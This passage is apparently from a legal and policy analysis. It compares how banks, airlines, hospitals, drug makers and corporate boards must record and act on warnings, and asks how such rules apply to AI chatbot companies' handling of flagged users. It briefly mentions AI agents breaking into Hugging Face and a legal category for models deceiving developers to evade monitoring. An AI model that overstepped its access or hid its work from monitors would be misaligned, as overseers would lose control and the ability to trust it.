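In the same case, the bank acted on one warning only in part. Scott Tucker, a payday lender, ran an illegal business through accounts in the names of companies that Native American tribes nominally owned. In September 2011, after press reports about him, an investigator at the bank told supervisors that Tucker "really does hide behind a bunch of shell companies". The bank closed the tribal companies' accounts but did not file a suspicious activity report. It left his other accounts open and opened new ones, and another $176 million from the business flowed in, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. It reported him only after receiving a subpoena in November 2013. OpenAI also closed an account without telling the authorities, and the user also came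 back, but unlike OpenAI, the bank had a clear legal duty to report.

Four agencies imposed penalties totaling $613 million on U.S. Bancorp, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Banking Dive reported that FinCEN's director said subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine that capping the alerts was "dangerous and ill-advised". By the time of the 2018 agreement, the bank had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

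An AI company that raises its threshold because its reviewers can't keep up is doing something similar to U.S. Bank, though probably without being wilfully blind to any particular user. Regulators did not need to prove that the bank knew about any particular customer, because failing to maintain an adequate monitoring programme was itself an offence. The statute's "willful" standard also includes reckless disregard in civil enforcement, and FinCEN noted that it had already told the industry that tying alert caps to staffing was reckless.

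A negligence claimant has no such statute to rely on but could use the same sort of evidence to prove breach. If an AI company's own tests showed that many conversations just below its threshold needed a response, and the company then stopped testing, jurors would probably find that hard to forgive. The claimant would still have to show that reviewing one more conversation would have prevented the harm.

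Regulators now want to concentrate on the worst failures. If a bank has properly established its anti-money-laundering programme, a rule proposed by FinCEN (2026) would let bank regulators take certain actions over how the bank runs it only for the most serious deficiencies. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar approach in July, focusing on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The U.S. Bank case would very likely still qualify because the practice went on for years and officials hid it, but a bank that only missed some alerts might avoid action.

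### Airlines and voluntary reporting

Airlines must carry flight-data and cockpit voice recorders on large passenger aircraft and report listed mechanical failures to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 96 hours. The FAA also requires each airline to run a safety management system to identify hazards, control the risks, and check that the controls work. The airline must keep the results of those checks for at least five years. It must also name an accountable executive, which makes it harder to argue that no one was responsible for a recorded hazard.

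Mandatory reports miss many near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Often only the crew know what happened. The FAA therefore has three main programmes that protect people and airlines from penalties if they volunteer the information.

- **Aviation Safety Reporting System.** Pilots, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, the space agency, which removes names before sharing them. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot has no recent violations. Accidents and crimes do not qualify.
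- **Aviation Safety Action Program.** Employees report to their own airline. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report and agrees on what to do. The programme excludes crimes, substance abuse, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety.
- **Flight Operational Quality Assurance.** The airline routinely analyses data from ordinary flights, looking for patterns such as unstable landings. Except for criminal or deliberate acts, the FAA won't use the data to punish the airline or its employees. In return, the airline needs an approved plan that includes procedures for correcting the dangers it finds and telling the FAA about the corrections.

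The last condition is the most useful for thinking about unacted signals because it requires an airline to have a way to act on what it finds. A company that only collected the data would not be protected.

In aviation, voluntarily disclosing a violation normally protects an airline only if it stops the violation immediately. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 aircraft. According to the FAA, Southwest kept flying the planes for about another week, making 1,451 more flights, and inspectors later found cracks in six of the planes. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The case also embarrassed the FAA, because one of its supervisors had known that the planes were still flying.

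These promises mainly restrict the FAA. Other federal rules prevent it from releasing much of the voluntary material to the public, but they don't create a general privilege that an airline can use against an injured passenger. Courts have disagreed about whether to create one themselves. In 1997, after an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court in Florida gave the airline's safety-action reports a qualified privilege, which claimants could overcome by showing enough need. In 2008, after a Comair crash in Lexington, Kentucky, another federal court refused to recognise any such privilege. A pilot who files a report therefore can't be sure it will stay out of a lawsuit.

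Congress has protected two other kinds of record more firmly. Claimants can obtain unpublished cockpit voice recordings only if a judge finds that a fair trial requires them. Claimants can't use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a claim for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. If the family of Elaine Herzberg had taken Uber to trial over the Tempe crash, the jury could have seen the timing of the car's detections but not the NTSB's conclusion about the probable cause.

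### Hospitals and patient safety

American privacy rules require hospitals to have systems that record and examine activity in electronic patient records. The resulting audit trail typically shows who opened a patient's record, when, what they viewed and what they changed. In a malpractice case, the trail can reveal more than the record itself.

A hospital's audit trail is good evidence of what staff did in the software, but much weaker evidence of what they did elsewhere. Suppose monitoring software warns at 2.10 a.m. that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a doctor's note says "alert reviewed overnight, patient stable". The hospital has a serious problem if the audit trail shows that nobody opened the alert until 5.40 and that the doctor wrote the note at 9 a.m., after the patient collapsed. But the doctor might have heard about the alert from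 a nurse and gone straight to the bedside without using a computer.

Courts often let claimants obtain hospital audit trails. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court reversed a judge's refusal and ordered a hospital to produce the audit trail for the period just after a patient's surgery. Hospitals commonly object that producing a trail is burdensome and that the patient has no reason to suspect tampering. The court accepted that a trail can be relevant to the care the patient received, as well as to suspected tampering.

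The jury then decides whether professional standards required the doctor to respond sooner. Expert witnesses testify about what a competent doctor would have done, but no single rule sets a response time for every alert. Research on alarm fatigue found that most alarms can be false, so the experts may well disagree. A hospital may also be liable for its employees' conduct.

A hospital that wants to learn from an error will probably write its own analysis, which the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects under certain conditions. The hospital can send information about errors to a patient safety organisation, a government-listed outside body that studies reports from many hospitals. Under the Act, this material, called patient safety work product, is privileged in federal and state courts. A claimant can't normally obtain it by subpoena or use it at trial, with a narrow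 exception for evidence of a crime.

The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, billing information or any other original record, or information that exists separately from the hospital's system for reporting to the safety organisation. In the sepsis example, the family could get the alert, the doctor's note and the audit trail. They probably couldn't get an analysis that the hospital wrote for the safety organisation, even if it concluded that three nurses had ignored similar alerts because the night shift was understaffed, though they could question those nurses under oath.

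Hospitals and claimants have disputed which records the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act protects from disclosure, especially incident reports that state law requires. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not withhold such reports by placing them in its patient safety system. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents, and the court found that the Act did not override that right.

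The Act is voluntary and doesn't require a hospital to fix the problems it finds. Another federal rule partly fills that gap by requiring hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to track adverse events, analyse their causes and take preventive action. An inspector can cite a hospital for failing to do this, but a citation doesn't compensate the patient.

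### Drug makers' audit trails

Drug companies work under a stricter recording rule, 21 CFR Part 11, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1997. It applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as laboratory results for a batch of tablets. Companies must use secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails to record when someone creates, changes or deletes an entry. A change must not obscure what was there before. Companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself and make it available to the FDA.

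Suppose a technician tests a batch, gets a result outside the permitted range, repeats the test, gets a better number and deletes the first one. With a proper audit trail, an inspector can see both results and when the first was deleted. An AI company that let managers overwrite a reviewer's recommendation without keeping the original would not meet this standard, though Part 11 does not apply to it.

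Part 11 governs how a drug company records a warning, and a separate manufacturing rule requires the company's quality unit to investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if the batch has already left the factory, and write down its conclusions. If the company ignores a bad result, the FDA can treat the drug as adulterated because of how the company made it, without proving that any tablet was harmful. The agency can then issue a warning letter, block imports or go to court.

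The FDA has enforced Part 11 less strictly than its wording suggests. In 2003 it announced that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail provision, but would still enforce the underlying manufacturing rules. Its inspectors also don't normally ask for a company's internal quality audits, because the agency wants them to be candid. That policy doesn't bind private claimants, and Part 11 contains no privilege, so someone injured by a drug can seek both the internal audits and the audit trail in discovery.

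### Company boards and red flags

Shareholders can also sue a company's directors for ignoring warnings, under a doctrine named after *In re Caremark* (1996). The doctrine comes from Delaware, where many large American companies, including OpenAI's main business, are incorporated. The Delaware Supreme Court gave the modern test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), which concerned another bank that had failed to file SARs. Directors breach their duty if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or have one but consciously fail to monitor it. The claim in *Stone* failed because the bank's board had a reasonable system, even though employees had not reported what they should have.

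These claims are hard to win because shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough. The suit is usually on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, and a victim who is not a shareholder gets nothing.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims somewhat easier to bring. An outbreak of listeria bacteria at Blue Bell, an ice-cream company, killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received several reports of contamination in the preceding years, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. The board had no food-safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to bring it such reports. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, reasoning that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee risks central to the company's business, as food safety is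 for an ice-cream maker.

The alleged failure in *Marchand* was that red flags never reached the directors, though the case is often cited as one about ignoring them. The minutes did not mention food safety, which helped the shareholders because a court could infer at that early stage that the board had probably not discussed it.

The suit over Boeing's 737 MAX involved both kinds of failure. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. In September 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed claims against the directors to proceed. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it. It also alleged that the directors treated the Lion Air crash mainly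 as a public relations problem and kept the plane flying without properly investigating its safety.

The Boeing directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. The court had assumed the allegations were true, so it never decided whether the directors acted in bad faith. Most of the detail came from internal records that the shareholders had obtained before suing. Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to such records in 2025, and they can now generally get only formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so the content of the minutes has become more important.

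A flag on a single ChatGPT account would rarely reach a board, and Delaware law doesn't require it to. The emails that two OpenAI employees reportedly sent to executives about poor monitoring of new models would better support a shareholder oversight claim. Shareholders could ask whether the company had any procedure for passing such warnings to the directors. Since *In re McDonald's* (2023), they can also bring such claims against senior officers, who must report serious warnings within their own areas of responsibility.

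### How well do these rules fit AI?

| Field | What must people record? | Who must act? | What happens if no one does? | What is shielded from lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | SARs and supporting documents, for five years; reasons for not filing are optional | The bank, usually within 30 days | Fines, criminal charges, sometimes personal penalties | The SAR and anything revealing it, but not the underlying facts |
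| Aviation | Flight data, listed failures, results of safety checks; many near-miss reports are voluntary | The airline, with a named accountable executive | Fines, or loss of protection from penalties | Some cockpit recordings and NTSB reports; courts disagree about voluntary reports |
| Hospitals | Medical records and activity in them | Clinicians, by professional standards; the hospital must address causes of error | Malpractice claims; action by inspectors | Analysis for a patient safety organisation, but not original records |
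| Drug making | Every creation, change or deletion of a required electronic record | The company's quality unit | Warning letters, import bans, court action | Nothing under Part 11 |
| Company boards | No fixed list, but minutes are important evidence | Directors and senior officers | Shareholder suits if they acted in bad faith | No special shield beyond ordinary legal privilege |

Banking rules are most relevant when a company flags a user, and aviation rules when it flags its own system. Hospital rules already apply when a hospital uses AI to monitor its patients. But chatbot companies differ from these industries in three ways that make the rules hard to copy.

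The first is the volume of flags and what happens to them afterwards. Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Those reports come from a much larger number of alerts. Napier AI, which sells monitoring software, cites a government finding that one large community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs.

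A high volume of false alarms doesn't make reporting impossible. But most suspicious activity reports (SARs) go into a database that investigators search when they need it, and a mistaken report may never lead to a visit from investigators. About 12 per cent of the investigations that the IRS's criminal division opened in fiscal 2025 began with a bank or similar filing, while nearly 89 per cent involved a main subject who had at least one filing. The reports seem more useful for adding to a case than for starting one. Someone planning an attack next week requires a much faster response, and the police can't respond that quickly to thousands of people a day.

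The high success rates in U.S. Bank's tests could also mislead an AI company. A test counted as a success if an investigator found the transaction suspicious enough to report, whether or not anyone had committed a crime. Chatbot reviewers would also reach high rates if they only had to decide that a message was worrying. Copying the airlines' method would create a different problem, because a committee that discusses each report in detail could not keep up with the output of a chatbot classifier.

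Privacy is the second difference. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in their bank's records, which made routine reporting easier to defend. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and thoughts of suicide, so a report containing those conversations exposes much more than a list of payments. The secrecy of SARs would also be harder to justify, because a user wrongly reported for planning violence might never find out or be able to correct the mistake. Aviation reports raise fewer privacy problems because most concern the crew's own work or the aircraft. Banks must also verify their customers' identities, whereas a chatbot company may have only an email address to give the police.

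Finally, AI companies lack a settled regulator and an agreed professional standard. U.S. Bank knew its caps were a problem because its OCC examiner had repeatedly warned it and FinCEN had warned the whole industry. The FAA regulates airlines, and a doctor can be compared with other doctors who had the same training. A content reviewer has no licence, and no professional body has decided how quickly a careful reviewer should open a flag or how many flags one person can handle in an hour. In a lawsuit, each side can hire an expert to describe reasonable monitoring, but neither expert can cite a standard the industry has accepted.

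## What must AI operators record and report?

Several laws now require AI companies to keep certain records or report certain accidents, and legislators have proposed more. These laws differ in whether they make a company record a signal, act on it, or report harm afterwards. Unlike banks, which must tell the government about suspicious payments they cannot explain, AI companies have no general duty to report suspicious users.

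### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The main logging duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring, policing and emergency medical triage, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk. A bank's fraud-detection software is not high-risk either, as the Act expressly excludes it from the credit-scoring category.

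Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify dangerous situations. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider that makes the system and the deployer that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short compared with the time a lawsuit can take. About eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the Tumbler Ridge attack, so a company in that position could have deleted its logs before the attack without breaking the six-month rule.

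The Act also gives little detail about what a log must contain. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding gaps in companies' compliance, counts a log as deficient if it lacks a timestamp, the system's output, the operator's identity or any risk flags. The checklist is sensible, but the Act lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. A hospital software provider could argue that Article 12 covers an alert but not a nurse's reason for dismissing it.

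Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Janssen considers it a stronger basis than Article 12 for demanding records that show whether someone could have intervened. But Article 14 sets no time limit for responding to a warning.

Two other provisions come closer to a duty to act. A deployer with reason to think that a system is dangerous even when used as instructed must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The "reason to" standard in both provisions resembles constructive knowledge, so a company might breach either duty by leaving a series of alerts unread.

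Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use. Article 73 requires a report to the national authority after a serious incident, which means one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
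- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report an incident once it finds that its system probably caused it, and generally within 15 days of learning about the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach of rights or disruption of critical infrastructure. An ignored alert that nearly led to a death does not count as a reportable incident.

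Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

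The status of Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reports, is less clear. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the logging and oversight articles. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU has also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, the two articles probably have little practical effect. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), so for now they can enforce other parts of the Act but can hardly enforce these two articles.

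Once the duties apply, they could help claimants as well as regulators, because breaching them could trigger the presumption of a defect under the EU's new product liability rules.

### The EU's rules for the largest models

Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must already track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This duty, in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

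A 2025 code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A provider has two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

The code also mentions near misses, but only in reports on serious incidents. Such a report should describe the chain of events and any pattern of near misses the provider has seen that seems connected with the incident. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might well count as a serious cybersecurity breach, in which case a full report would probably mention the alert that staff had investigated and dismissed two weeks earlier. If the agents had been stopped in time, the code would not have required a report about that alert.

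### Frontier-model laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of incident:

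- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes a death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

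SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Eight people died in the Tumbler Ridge attack, so the law would probably not have required a report even after the shooting.

Only the provision on deception can apply when nobody has been hurt. It might cover a flag showing that an AI agent had hidden its work from a monitor. However, the developer decides whether the event shows a materially higher risk, so a reviewer who dismisses the flag as a glitch has in effect decided that there is nothing to report.

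SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report serious dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter. If the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring had used such a channel, the company would have had to tell them what it was doing about the problem, though it would not have had to agree with them.

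Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Violations include failing to follow the safety framework that the developer must publish, which has to explain how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. In a negligence case, by contrast, a company's breach of its own rules is only evidence of negligence. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but this does not make them privileged, so a claimant could still try to obtain them in discovery.

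New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter reporting deadline. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state after determining that it has occurred. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by requiring a report when a developer's technical or administrative controls failed critically, if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A monitoring system whose urgent alerts repeatedly went unread might have met that description before anyone was injured. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the Act's definitions much closer to California's, so New York will also require most reports only after harm occurs.

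### California's chatbot law and the bill that stalled

California's SB 243 concerns individual users rather than the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses. It applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. That definition can include ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots, according to *AB 1988* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill.

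SB 243 requires an operator to have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

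SB 243 requires operators to act on a signal, but software can do this alone. If ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam Raine to seek help, as OpenAI says, a company in OpenAI's position could argue that it had complied even if no employee had read the flagged messages. The law also requires no equivalent protocol for users who threaten other people.

A bill by Assembly Member Gail Pellerin, AB 1988, would have filled both gaps. It defined a "credible crisis expression" as a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, judged from context and not from keywords alone. The amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) sets out what would follow:

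1. The operator runs a monitoring system that looks for such statements.
2. When it detects one, the chatbot warns the user and offers a crisis line.
3. If it detects another within 72 hours, the chatbot stops the conversation.
4. The conversation stays suspended until an employee or agent of the operator has read the statements in context and chosen a response.
5. The reviewer records the reasons for that choice.

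The operator would also have had to document every credible crisis expression it detected and report the list each year, with personal information removed.

AB 1988 originally proposed a 20-minute pause that ended automatically. The amended version made a person responsible for ending it, which would have changed what happens when no one at a company sees a flag. In an ordinary queue, a flag can wait for weeks while the user carries on, but under the amended bill the user would be locked out until a person ended the pause, and would probably complain. The amended requirement resembles the pause rule that OpenAI adopted for its own agents after the Hugging Face break-in.

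The bill had weaknesses too. A novelist whose drafts triggered the system twice could lose access until a reviewer was free. A user who made only one threat, however detailed, would receive just the automatic warning. The bill also set no minimum accuracy for the monitoring system, so a detector could miss most threats and leave reviewers with few cases to examine.

The Assembly passed AB 1988, but the bill's author cancelled three Senate committee hearings in June 2026, including the one listed as final. The legislative session ended on 31 August, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). The bill has probably died, though another legislator could reintroduce its provisions.

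### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

In Canada, the first response was a set of voluntary promises from OpenAI. According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, the company said it would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, replied that such companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and called for a national minimum.

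Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes of McGill University urged ministers not to begin with mandatory reporting. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), they warned that mandatory reporting would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a very large scale. They also said that a police report is a last resort, useful only once harm is close. They wanted a regulator that would know in advance how each company flags content and when it calls the police.

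The government's *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), introduced on 10 June 2026, largely follows this approach. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose duties on large chatbot services as well as social media. Several of its provisions concern safety signals.

If a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The same applies to suicide and self-harm. As in California, software can do all this without any of the operator's employees reading the conversation. The bill also provides that operators need not search proactively for harmful content, though a chatbot can hardly respond to a threat its software has not recognised.

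The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when an operator should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This standard is much lower than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI looked for in June 2025, and it does not mention imminence. A reviewer applying it to the attacker's account would have found it much harder to justify closing the case.

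But the bill contains no general duty to follow these guidelines. Its penalties are for breaches of duties, so an operator that ignored the guidelines might avoid a penalty. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* puts the penalties for administrative violations at up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue. An injured person could still cite the guidelines in a negligence claim as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

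Each operator would also have to submit a digital safety plan and publish most of it. For chatbots, the plan would have to give any criteria the company uses for calling the police, the number of times it called them, and the staff and other resources it devotes to safety. It would also have to explain how the company sorted and responded to flags from users. It would not have to give the number of flags raised by the company's own classifiers or how many of those flags reviewers closed, so the public could not tell how many cases the company had considered referring to the police.

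The record-keeping duty has a similar gap. Operators must keep the records needed to determine whether they comply with their duties. Since calling the police would not be a duty, a company could argue that it need not keep a record of why it decided against a call. The bill requires social media services to preserve violent content for a year after removing it, but has no matching rule for chatbots.

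British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). A stricter law would be easier to challenge in court. *Bill C-34* (2026), the Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill, already lists the constitutional protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. A duty to give private conversations to the police would raise that issue much more directly.

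None of this is law yet. On 5 December 2026, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The police guidelines would take longer. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) quotes an opposition member who told the House that the government estimates that appointing the new regulator and issuing rules or guidance would take 12 to 18 months or more.

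### Proposals for AI incident reporting

Most of the laws above require a report only after harm. Several proposals would go further and collect near misses, as aviation does.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. It distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system leads to harm, from a hazard, in which it plausibly could. An ignored warning might qualify as a hazard. But the framework's 29 criteria mainly cover the harm, the people affected and the AI system, so a report could be complete without identifying who had been warned. The framework is voluntary for governments and companies.

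Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed a hybrid reporting system for the United States in 2024. Organisations would have to report some incidents to the government and could report others voluntarily, and members of the public could also submit reports. Allowing reports from the public would help in a case like Jane Doe's, because she could have told someone other than OpenAI about the man she accuses, but it would help less when only the company's staff had seen a flag.

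In a 2025 paper on reporting systems for general-purpose AI, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied nine safety-critical industries. They define incidents to include events that could have caused harm. They set out the choices a government has to make, such as whether reporters stay anonymous and whether reports go to a regulator or to a separate body that cannot punish anyone, but do not recommend a single design. NASA is such a separate body for pilots.

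These proposals cannot by themselves prevent a report from being used in a lawsuit. In the United States, that protection would normally require legislation, like the Act that protects hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations. Without such a law, a company that voluntarily reported a near miss would risk giving a future claimant a well-organised account of what it had known.

### A dismissed flag that led to no harm

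Suppose the reviewer in the invented case reads the user's messages about attacking a former workplace, decides the user is only venting, and closes the flag. Nobody is hurt over the next year. The table shows whether anyone outside the company would find out about the flag.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What it requires | Would the dismissed flag come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logging and oversight duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Recording; some action; reports after harm | No, because an ordinary chatbot is not covered |
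| EU AI Act, largest models | In force | Recording and reporting of serious incidents | Only if it formed part of a pattern connected with a later serious incident |
| SB 53 | In force | Reports, mostly after harm; a response to some staff warnings | No |
| RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Reports, mostly after harm | No |
| SB 243 | In force; annual reports from July 2027 | Automatic action on suicide and self-harm; annual reports | No, because the threat was to other people |
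| AB 1988 | Probably dead | Recording; action; human review after a second detection; annual reports | Yes, as an anonymous entry in an annual report |
| Bill C-34 | In committee | Some recording; automatic action; a published safety plan | Only if an inspector asked or an employee came forward |
| OECD and academic proposals | Voluntary or not adopted | Reports of harm and, in some versions, near misses | Only if someone decided that it was a near miss |

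AB 1988 would have required the most disclosure, but even it would have required operators only to record the reviewer's reasons, not to include them in their annual report to the state.

Most of these regimes require a company to report only what it recognises as an incident or a near miss, and a company that dismisses a flag has already decided that there was no danger. Often it will be right, since the user may have been venting, in which case the flag was a false positive and there was no near miss to report. But the user may instead have bought a weapon and then changed their mind, and the company's records would look the same.

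To tell these cases apart, someone would have to re-check a sample of closed flags, much as U.S. Bank's staff checked transactions just below the alert threshold. None of the rules in the table expressly requires this. Article 72 of the EU's Act comes closest. It requires providers to analyse how their systems perform in use, so they could reasonably be expected to check the flags their reviewers dismissed, but it will not cover ordinary chatbots.

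Otherwise, the case might come out only through an employee who thinks the reviewer was wrong. Bill C-34 would let employees write to the Commission about their company's compliance and ask it to keep their identity confidential. SB 53's protections would probably not help, because an attack on one workplace is unlikely to reach its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

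## Does liability for ignored warnings discourage logging?

Current AI laws leave most chatbot companies free to decide how closely they monitor users and how much they record. If logs help injured people win lawsuits, a company might protect itself by monitoring users less or keeping fewer records. A company that cares only about its own costs will not create a record if the record adds more to its expected liability than the company saves by preventing harm.

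### When is it cheaper not to know?

Suppose the users of a chatbot would carry out 10 attacks a year if nobody monitored them. Each attack causes $10 million of harm, and the company pays that amount whenever it loses a lawsuit. It has three options:

- It does not monitor. Victims can rarely show that it should have known, so they win 5 per cent of cases.
- It runs a classifier for $1 million a year but does nothing about the flags. Victims find the flags in discovery and win 40 per cent of cases.
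- It spends $7 million on the classifier and on people who act on the flags, which prevents four attacks. In the other six cases the log sometimes reveals a mistake, and victims win 20 per cent.

| Option | Attacks | Expected damages | Cost of monitoring | Total cost to the company | Harm plus monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 | $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $100 million |
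| Monitoring without action | 10 | $40 million | $1 million | $41 million | $101 million |
| Monitoring with action | 6 | $12 million | $7 million | $19 million | $67 million |

The last column leaves out damages because they only move money from the company to the victims. Monitoring and acting on warnings is by far the best option for everyone combined, but the company does best by not monitoring.

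In general, monitoring with action pays for the company only if

(N₀ − N₁) × p₀ × D > N₁ × (p₁ − p₀) × D + C

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of attacks without and with monitoring, p₀ and p₁ are the victims' chances of winning in each case, D is the damages for one attack, and C is the cost of monitoring. The left side is what the company saves because fewer attacks happen, $2 million in the example. On the right side, the log adds $9 million to the expected damages for the remaining attacks, and monitoring costs another $7 million.

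Now suppose courts treat a failure to monitor as careless, so victims win 30 per cent of cases against a company that did not monitor. Not monitoring then costs the company $30 million, and monitoring and acting on the flags becomes the cheapest option at $19 million. It is the cheapest option whenever the victims' chance of winning against a company that did not monitor is above 19 per cent. However, a company that does not intend to act on its flags would still prefer not to have them unless that chance is above 41 per cent.

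In this example, the log is only part of the reason monitoring costs the company more than not looking. If reviewers kept such good notes that victims won just 5 per cent of the remaining cases, monitoring and acting on warnings would still cost $10 million, compared with $5 million for not looking. Not looking would be cheaper even if companies that monitor and act had complete immunity, because reviewers and software alone cost more than $5 million.

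### What economists predict

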